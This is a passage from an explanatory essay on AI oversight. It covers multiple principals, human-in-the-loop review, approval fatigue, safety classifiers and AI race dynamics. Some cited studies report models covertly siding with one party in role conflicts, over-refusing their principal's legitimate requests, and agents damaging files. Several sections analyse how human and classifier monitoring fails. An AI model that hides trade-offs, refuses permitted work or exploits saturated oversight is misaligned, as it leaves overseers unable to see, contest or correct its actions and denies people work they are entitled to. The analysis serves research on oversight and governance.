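The board may expect the lorries to be quiet, while the neighbours expect them to be loud. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that such disagreements change how a system should combine people's interests. It starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about *Pareto-optimal* policies, which can't be improved for one principal without making another worse off. If all the principals have the same beliefs, every such policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities. If their beliefs differ, keeping the weights fixed can leave every principal expecting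 less than they would under another policy.

Their example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer to bet on the colour before they see the cake.

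No fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's share of the total weight is below one third, Bob always gets the whole cake. If it is above two thirds, Alice always gets it. If it is between the two, the robot always cuts the cake in half. The solution is to multiply each person's starting weight by the probability they gave to what the robot then observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 to 0.1, and Alice gets the whole cake.

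A delivery agreement could similarly give the neighbours more say if the measured noise exceeds the board's forecast. But the same rule would reduce their say if they had been too pessimistic, even though the lorries still disturbed them. It would penalise people for being badly informed, which is hard to justify when the system can harm them. The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. And whoever loses the bet must stick to the agreement.

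### Tests with language models

These designs also depend on AI systems that can keep several people's wishes apart. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on this. They describe the task as maximising a weighted sum, but only over actions that respect rules about authority and private information. In one test, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asked to continue it. In another, the model had to guard data, such as salaries, that only some users were allowed to see. In the last, it had to schedule a meeting for people who were free at different times.

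Conflict between users made most models less accurate. GPT-5.6-Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when users agreed and 86.8% when they did not. For Qwen3.5-397B, the figures were 92.4% and 82.0%. But the presence of several users does not fully explain the drop. In a check on four other models, Yang and colleagues gave each model only the request of one top-ranking user at a time. This helped two of the models, made almost no difference to another and made the last one worse.

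In the data test, models tended to protect secrets in ways that hindered people with a right to see them. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping authorised users. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.1 for helping them, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth.

The clearest evidence that serving separate principals is difficult comes from tests in which models arranged meetings. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time. Four other models succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often when one organiser spoke for all the participants, with the same people and timetables. However, the users were simulated, and success fell by up to 28 percentage points when a weaker model played them.

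The tests measured obedience to a stated rule, but models may not apply a ranking reliably when instructions come from several sources. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions from sources such as an operator, a user and a saved note. When an operator's instruction came first, every Qwen model followed the later instruction in most conflicts. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed the first instruction more often than not when it came from the developer. A keyword count found that at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned a conflict or hedged.

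When given no rule, models tend to choose a side without telling the user. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) told five small and mid-sized models to adopt two opposing roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of cases when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but they stated it openly in only 22% of their answers to actual tasks. When the roles were buyer and seller, 48% of answers sided with the buyer and 14% with the seller. Of the answers that looked like compromises, 62% leaned towards the buyer. The experiment used assigned roles rather than real people, but hidden choices of this kind would make oversight difficult because people can't contest trade-offs they don't know about.

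Other tests reward loyalty to one party. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), 13 models each acted for one person while talking to another, for instance selling a car without revealing the lowest price the seller would accept. Nine models failed their principal in at most 19.5% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mainly because they refused the principal's legitimate requests. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents of this kind.

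Such loyalty may suit a car seller, but it offers little to the neighbours. If the board tells its agent to defend the fast plan, giving in to the neighbours' complaints would be disloyal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) recommends training agents to be loyal to their principal except when an action would break the law. The neighbours' protection would then depend on what the law requires.

### A rival that ignores the neighbours

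Suppose the firm does count the neighbours, and its system works perfectly. The firm earns 7 while a rival that ignores its own neighbours earns 10. The rival can use the difference to cut prices or attract investors, until the careful firm gives up the policy or loses its business. Voluntary oversight passes Test A, because a board that wants to respect the neighbours gets a system that does so, but it fails Test B, because a board under pressure can reduce the neighbours' weight to zero.

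The most direct remedy is a legal mandate that every firm take harm to the neighbours into account, so that the rival earns 7 too. A charge for the harm could have the same effect without covering the full loss of 12, because any charge above 3 makes the fast plan worth less than 7 to the board.

Online advertising presents a similar problem. Publishers want AI assistants to show their advertisements, the companies that run the assistants gain nothing from doing so, and users would rather not see them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) argues that technical standards alone cannot resolve this conflict. It proposes either revenue sharing or a legal duty like the "must-carry" rules in broadcast television, and says neither would be politically easy. Such a duty would make multi-principal oversight a coordination remedy as well as a delegation remedy, and the oversight would pass Test B if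 someone enforced the duty.

Customer demand is a weaker reply in this example. The customers get 6 from either plan, so they have no selfish reason to prefer the careful firm. To close the gap, they would have to know which plan the firm had chosen and care enough about the neighbours to pay it 3 more. Reliable logs could help them learn the plan but would not make them care about the neighbours. Unlike shoppers who ask for a comparison table to protect themselves, the neighbours depend on someone else to ask.

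Changing who owns the firm would change what its board wants. If the neighbours owned all of it, the fast plan would be worth 10 − 12 = −2 to them and the careful plan 7. They would choose the careful plan without a mandate, as long as the firm could survive on the lower profit. A small shareholding would give them some of the profit but no control over the decision. People harmed elsewhere would still have no say.

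Rivals could also own an AI system together. Critch and Russell hope that better ways of combining interests will make joint ownership attractive enough for countries to share a powerful system instead of racing to build their own. In the cake example, a shared robot that settles bets gives each person an expected payoff of 27, compared with 20 from an even split. Sharing could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but only between the owners, who could still agree on a plan that leaves the neighbours out.

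## Keeping a human in the loop

Weights, votes and shared ownership can settle whose wishes an AI system should follow, but the system may still misread those wishes or face a case nobody planned for. The most familiar safeguard is a *human in the loop*, a requirement that a person approve the system's action or be able to stop it.

People use "human in the loop" for several arrangements. Under *approval before action*, the system waits for someone to say yes. Under *supervision*, it carries on unless someone interrupts. Under *review afterwards*, someone inspects the finished work, corrects what they can and changes the system's instructions for next time.

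In the office-supplies example, a $120 payment went to a fraudster. An approver could have stopped it only if the screen showed that the bank account was new and they had time to ring the supplier. A supervisor would have needed an alert and a delay before the money left. An auditor reading the logs at the end of the month would have been too late to stop the payment, but could have prevented the next one to the same account.

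The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The overseer needs a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's decision, the authority to override it, and intentions that suit the job. The paper adds training and enough time, and notes that overseers can use their authority only if they don't fear their employer will punish them for it. For example, a clerk who may refuse any payment but loses a bonus for every late one has little practical authority to refuse.

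Oversight can fail when just one of these is missing. The operator of the Uber car had a brake pedal and the authority to use it, but the software sounded its alert only about 0.2 seconds before impact.

### What a person adds

People know things that never reached the agent. An employee might have recognised the folder of contracts that a chain of agents was about to delete from the company's storage.

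Most interventions seem to be of this kind. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use AI agents to write code. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or a correction.

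A person can also stop an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a database, and can be held responsible for the decision. An AI agent has no licence or savings to lose, but a court can question an accountant who approved a payment, and a professional body can take away the accountant's licence.

### How people answer the question

All of this assumes that the person thinks about the request. Psychologists have long studied *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. The European Union paper cites a 2017 study of aviation and similar fields, which found that time pressure can make this bias worse.

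The paper also describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals who made decisions about hiring or lending. Some received recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Overseers like these would do little to help the neighbours in the delivery example.

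Governments nevertheless came to rely on human oversight. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe it for government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require.

The evidence on AI agents is newer, and much of it comes from companies that sell them. Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything.

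Anthropic tested whether people notice a bad request by having 1,053 paid professional testers work through coding sessions in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not protecting their own files, which may have made them careless, though they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those it rates too risky. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped only six that it would have allowed, so adding all the testers' reviews to the classifier's would have raised the share blocked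 from 89.0% to 89.6%. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests wear people out. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) notes that the classifier still missed 11%, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have blocked attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

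*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not tell the user enough. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the file contains. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when a deadline was close. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness or haste more than trust.

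Even among the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, too small a difference to count as evidence that developers who review code more carefully also review actions more carefully. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much each developer used agents. The developers volunteered and reported their own behavior, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

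A similar drift occurs when people review an AI's work afterwards. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Across 11,429 reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of each reviewer's work to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

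The agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They lean towards habit as the explanation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Better code could also explain this pattern, though, because it would give reviewers less to comment on.

Users can stop approving an AI agent's individual actions and still oversee its work. New Claude Code users let it act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to supervising the work. The figures don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments, and an interruption may come after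 a harmful command has run.

### One reviewer and 1,200 actions

Time limits how much a reviewer can check, even one who never tires. Suppose a firm runs 20 agents that each take 60 actions an hour, for a total of 1,200. A reviewer who needs 90 seconds for a real check can cover 40 actions an hour, or about 3%. To check everything, the firm would need 30 reviewers for its 20 agents.

Management researchers use the term *span of control* for the number of workers a manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues argue that firms need to know the equivalent for AI, which is how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. In this example, an expert can oversee only two thirds of one agent, because checking a single agent's 60 actions takes 90 minutes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan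 and colleagues (2026), includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of using many agents together.

The reviewer could speed up to three seconds per action, but would then reach the 50th request in two and a half minutes. From the 50th request on, Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands.

A better plan is to sort the actions first. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, about 10 of the 1,200 actions would be irreversible, and the reviewer could check them all in 15 minutes. The other 45 minutes would cover 30 reversible actions that might do harm before someone undid them, such as changing a customer's access to an account. The rest could be reviewed afterwards.

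Suppose that one of the 1,200 actions is both dangerous and irreversible. The reviewer's chance of stopping it depends heavily on how they spend the hour:

| Method | Actions checked | Chance of stopping the dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| Check a random sample for 90 seconds each | 40 | 3%, if the reviewer never makes a mistake |
| Look at every action for 3 seconds | 1,200 | About 5%, if the reviewer does as well as Anthropic's testers did late in a session |
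| Check whatever a filter marks as irreversible | About 10, plus false alarms | 90%, if the filter finds nine in ten such actions and the reviewer never makes a mistake |

The last method depends heavily on the filter's accuracy. If the filter wrongly marks 2% of the reversible actions, it adds about 24 false alarms, and the reviewer can still cope. At 5% it adds about 60, and the reviewer can't finish the queue within the hour. The share of irreversible actions also depends on the type of work. Anthropic's 0.8% is an AI model's estimate from a sample in which nearly half the actions were software engineering. If a firm's agents mainly made payments, a tenth of their actions might be irreversible, and the firm would need three reviewers for those alone.

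Firms can make the sorting easier. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could undo the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests permissions that people without a software background can set in terms of everyday consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. Firms can also make more actions reversible, for instance by keeping copies of deleted files or holding outgoing payments for an hour.

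### When rivals drop the check-ins

A firm that pays for three reviewers has to compete with firms that pay for none. Critch described where this could lead when answering objections to the Production Web story. An automated chief executive follows its board's wishes closely, partly because it holds regular check-ins with the directors. The directors realize that the check-ins make the company slower than its rivals, so they tell the system to act without check-ins. It may warn them that more of its decisions will differ from what they want, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. All the boards wish the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement.

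The system obeys its board throughout, so making it more obedient would not restore the check-ins. The check-ins pass Test A because a cautious board can use them to correct the system, but they fail Test B because a board under pressure can cancel them. Critch concedes that less burdensome ways of keeping a system aligned with its board would make the trade-off less tempting, but argues that researchers could do more good by working out how companies might bargain with one another.

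The account is hypothetical, but there are signs of such a temptation. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code submissions than those who don't. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the company's classifier may not explain the whole difference. Still, a manager who sees that figure will find it hard to defend a manual check that might catch one dangerous command in twenty. The manager may be right to drop that check if something better replaces it, but competition gives managers the same reason to drop a slow check that works.

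Pressure on overseers can also come from inside an organisation. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian government system known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets favoured volume over accuracy. Different targets might have helped, but an agreement among competitors would not have, because the agency had no rival to keep up with.

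### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot do the job may still be held responsible for it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, because they take the blame and protect the technical system, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the driver. The operator of the Uber car is an obvious candidate, as the only person to face criminal liability for the crash.

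Agents could make this much more common. If a reviewer clicks "approve" 1,200 times an hour, the firm's logs will contain a valid human approval for every harmful action. Anyone tracing responsibility would identify the reviewer, although the managers who set the pace had far more influence over the result. One argument for keeping a person in the loop is that someone can then be held responsible. This argument is weaker here because holding a person responsible for a decision makes sense only if they had a fair chance to make a different one.

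Green argues that human oversight policies let vendors and government agencies avoid accountability in much this way, and proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification and evidence through a democratic process. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law article, likewise urges policymakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine, rather than just add a person to the machine.

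A firm could gather the evidence Green asks for by mixing harmless test requests into its reviewers' work, much as Anthropic did, and recording how many they refuse of those they should. If they refuse only 5% of those, the firm can no longer plausibly blame the individual reviewer who approved a request that did real harm.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

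The law is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since the developers who knew about problems with agents still approved actions without reading them. The article requires oversight to match a system's risks and autonomy, but it sets no minimum time for a check and no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. Technical standards could fill in some of these details. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had come out by then, and it covers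 quality management.

The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028. Once the duty applies, a firm will not be able to undercut its rivals in the EU by removing human oversight from a high-risk system. It may still be able to do so by giving each overseer too many decisions to check, unless regulators treat that as a breach of the duty to make oversight effective.

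## The case for coordination: when careful actors lose

A manager who gives each overseer too many decisions to check may know that the checks have become useless. Supporters of coordination remedies think such managers are common and that few of them mean harm. In their view, well-meaning people order risky acts because they would otherwise lose to a rival who did, and obedient AI systems carry out those orders.

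Governments face this pressure too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons could cause serious accidents. Work expected the United States to adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

Leaders of AI companies describe their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a pause would probably be worth supporting if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. The economists Fudenberg and Koh quote both remarks in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is so hard if each firm would slow down along with the others.

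### Careful or fast

Suppose two firms sell the same kind of AI service. Each can be careful and test every new version thoroughly, or be fast and release it with little testing. In each cell, the first number is what firm A earns and the second is what firm B earns:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 10, 10 | 3, 14 |
| A is fast | 14, 3 | 6, 6 |

If B is careful, A earns 14 by going fast and 10 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 6 by going fast and 3 by being careful. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both go fast and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

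Now suppose each firm delegates the decision to an AI system that serves its interests perfectly. Each system compares the numbers and chooses to go fast. Neither choice comes from misalignment between a system and its firm, so better alignment would not change the result. Agent identity and reliable logs would not change it either, because they would show two properly authorised decisions to go fast.

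### Making caution pay

A large enough penalty can change those decisions. Going fast earns a firm 4 more than being careful when its rival is careful, and 3 more when its rival is fast. An expected penalty above 4 therefore makes being careful the better choice in both cases. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the firm. If the regulator catches one fast firm in ten, the fine has to exceed 40, which is almost three times what a fast firm earns even when its rival is careful. Liability for harm can work the same way, but a firm may go bankrupt before it has paid in full.

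If the penalty were between 3 and 4, each firm would choose the opposite of what the other chose, so one firm's caution would encourage the other to speed up.

Firms can also discipline each other if they compete repeatedly. Suppose each is careful as long as the other is, but goes fast forever after the first breach. A firm that cheats gains 4 in that round, because it earns 14 instead of 10. It then loses 4 in every later round, because it earns 6 instead of 10. Let $\delta$ be how much a firm values the next round compared with the present one. Staying careful is at least as good as cheating if

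$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \geq 14 + \frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \geq \frac{14-10}{14-6} = 0.5.$$

So caution can last if each firm values the next round at least half as much as the present one. A firm that expects a single winner to take the whole market next year has little to lose in later rounds, so the threat won't restrain it.

The threat also depends on quick discovery. If a breach stays hidden for one extra round, the cheat earns 14 twice, and $\delta$ has to be at least 0.71. AI companies can hide a breach because they use new models internally before they release them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. When the risk of disaster is moderate, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. Otherwise, a cheat can build a lasting lead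 before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal research could shorten the delay.

### The race to build the first powerful AI

The two-firm game treats caution as all or nothing and leaves out the chance of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models degrees of caution and the chance of disaster in a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$ and otherwise succeeds.

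A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all $n$ teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in place of a rival is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it also makes its own victory more dangerous, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance at

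$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at total safety if this number is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher $\mu$ means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu = 2$, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's capability |
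|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because teams can judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But if skill matters little and enmity is low, making everyone's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. And if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

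This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who want firms to reveal more. But the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level only once, so they can use what they learn about a rival to decide how much to gamble, but they cannot punish the rival for gambling. Firms that can respond to each other over time need information to make the threat of retaliation work. The result about ignorance is therefore a weak argument for secrecy among companies that release new models every few months.

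People seem to feel some of the same pressures. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices reflected early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just a taste for risk.

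### A dilemma or an assurance problem

Some critics accept that firms and states are racing but deny that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If a lone fast firm in the two-firm game earned 8 instead of 14, each firm would do best by matching its rival. Against a careful rival, being careful would earn 10 rather than 8, and against a fast one, going fast would still earn 6 rather than 3. This is an *assurance problem*, or Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

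In an assurance problem, a firm will be careful if it is confident enough that its rival will be, whereas in a dilemma it goes fast even if it is certain of that. Let $p$ be the probability that the rival is careful. A careful firm expects to earn $10p + 3(1-p)$ and a fast one $8p + 6(1-p)$, so being careful is better if $p$ is above 0.6. With the original payoff of 14 in place of 8, going fast is better even if $p = 1$.

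Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use the same reasoning to identify five factors that make AI companies likelier to cooperate on safety. Each corresponds to a number in the example:

- *High trust:* a company thinks others are likelier to be careful, so $p$ rises.
- *Shared upside:* companies gain more when all are careful, so the 10 rises.
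- *Low exposure:* a careful company loses less to a fast rival, so the 3 rises.
- *Low advantage:* a company gains less by being the only fast one, so the 14 or 8 falls.
- *Shared downside:* companies do worse when all are fast, so the 6 falls.

These factors can partly replace one another. For example, if careful firms could count on some government contracts, the 3 might rise to 5. Each firm in the assurance problem would then need to be only a little over 33% confident that its rival will be careful, instead of 60%.

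Whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance problem may depend on how likely they think a disaster is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, considers two sides that could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Suppose a side that builds it alone loses control with probability $q$. If $W$ is the value of winning and $D$ the harm of a disaster, building alone is better than a mutual pause only if $(1-q)W > qD$. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dilemma becomes an assurance problem once $q$ passes 10%. The harm of losing to the other side doesn't affect this threshold, because neither side loses in a mutual pause, but it does affect how confident each side must be that the other will pause before it does so itself.

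Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result for two states, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In their model, a sufficiently capable leader may also pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three outcomes:

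- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each prefers to pause if the other does, so they face an assurance problem.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

Roussel and colleagues think that leaders increasingly fear losing control but that competition still dominates. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

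Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. They call the race a trust dilemma, because a state that fears superintelligence enough to race for it should also fear the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are more cautious. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, they find that countries may still accelerate when the risks seem larger than the benefits of coming first, although cooperation is then more stable.

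Supporters of the incentive position can accept much of this and still want coordination remedies. If one side thinks the chance of disaster is 1% and the other thinks it is 20%, the first may still prefer to build, and the second has good reason not to trust it. Even when both prefer a mutual pause, each needs evidence that the other has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that suspect their rival might never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may do the same or stop at once. In that middle range, faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait until the other has stopped.

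The right coordination remedy therefore depends on which problem firms face. Firms in an assurance problem mainly need a way to verify that others comply. Firms in a dilemma also need a penalty or a credible threat of retaliation.

### Can safety sell?

Another objection is that customers will reward careful firms. A company that sells an unsafe product can lose sales, its reputation and money in court. If these losses lower the payoff of any firm that goes fast by more than 4, both firms in the two-firm game will choose to be careful without a regulator.

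Askell and colleagues accept that markets give companies incentives to make their products safe, but expect these incentives to be weak for AI. Customers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is, and if they wait for failures, the first one may do great damage. Companies may misjudge the risk themselves. Much of the harm also falls on people other than the buyer and seller, as when a court buys a biased tool and uses it to assess defendants. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation and liability, together with market pressure, make drug companies bear more of the cost of failures.

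Speed may also be worth less than firms believe. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn what customers want, and it may face clearer rules. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that these advantages often outweigh those of coming first, and that a race to the bottom is less likely when the first company gains no real advantage. Their argument covers the more pessimistic case in which coming first does give a company an advantage.

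### Fear of one's own disaster

A firm's owners and staff have reason to be careful, because they would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, but each firm weighs only its own loss. If a disaster would ruin three equal firms, a firm deciding whether to speed up counts only a third of the harm to the industry and none of the harm to the public.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one lab adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down only part of the way.

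Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then sets the strength of the competition so that the labs choose the assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The model can suggest how much a common rule would achieve if competition explains the speed, but it can't establish that competition is the cause. Surprisingly, the model also implies that if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Real labs, however, publish late and keep some of their research private.

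Firms may race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) even when they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that this happens when the market grows beyond a critical size. A firm that drops out of such a race is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show when the objection succeeds. If the risk of disaster is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and self-interested firms can keep to a safe pace without a government. If the risk is low, they cannot sustain a safe pace. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and a firm that slows down alone may lose by it. In one of their examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit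 of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. This small difference is enough to keep both racing, although both would be better off at the safe pace.

These firms know the true risk, whereas real firms have to estimate it. A firm that underestimates the danger will keep racing even when fear for its own survival ought to stop it.

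## The case for regulation, liability and standards

A firm that underestimates the danger of its product may still respond to a fine, a lawsuit or an insurer's refusal to cover it. Regulation, liability and standards work through such pressures, so they can restrain firms even when those firms don't trust one another or agree on how likely a disaster is.

In the two-firm game, a careful firm earns 10 against a careful rival but only 3 against a fast one. If a regulator enforces a law requiring thorough testing, neither firm has to fear losing customers to a rival that tests less, and both earn 10.

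Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it does to others. Suppose a firm that goes fast causes harm of 8 to outsiders and has to pay for all of it. Against a careful rival, going fast now earns the firm 14 − 8 = 6, while being careful earns it 10. Against a fast rival, going fast earns it 6 − 8 = −2, while being careful earns it 3. Both firms now prefer to be careful, and no official had to decide which tests they should run.

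Standards are written descriptions of good practice, such as how to isolate a model during testing. They carry no penalties of their own, but regulators, courts and insurers all need a definition of adequate care, and a standard can provide one. A regulator can accept compliance with a standard as compliance with the law, a court can treat a firm that fell short of it as careless, and an insurer can charge that firm more.

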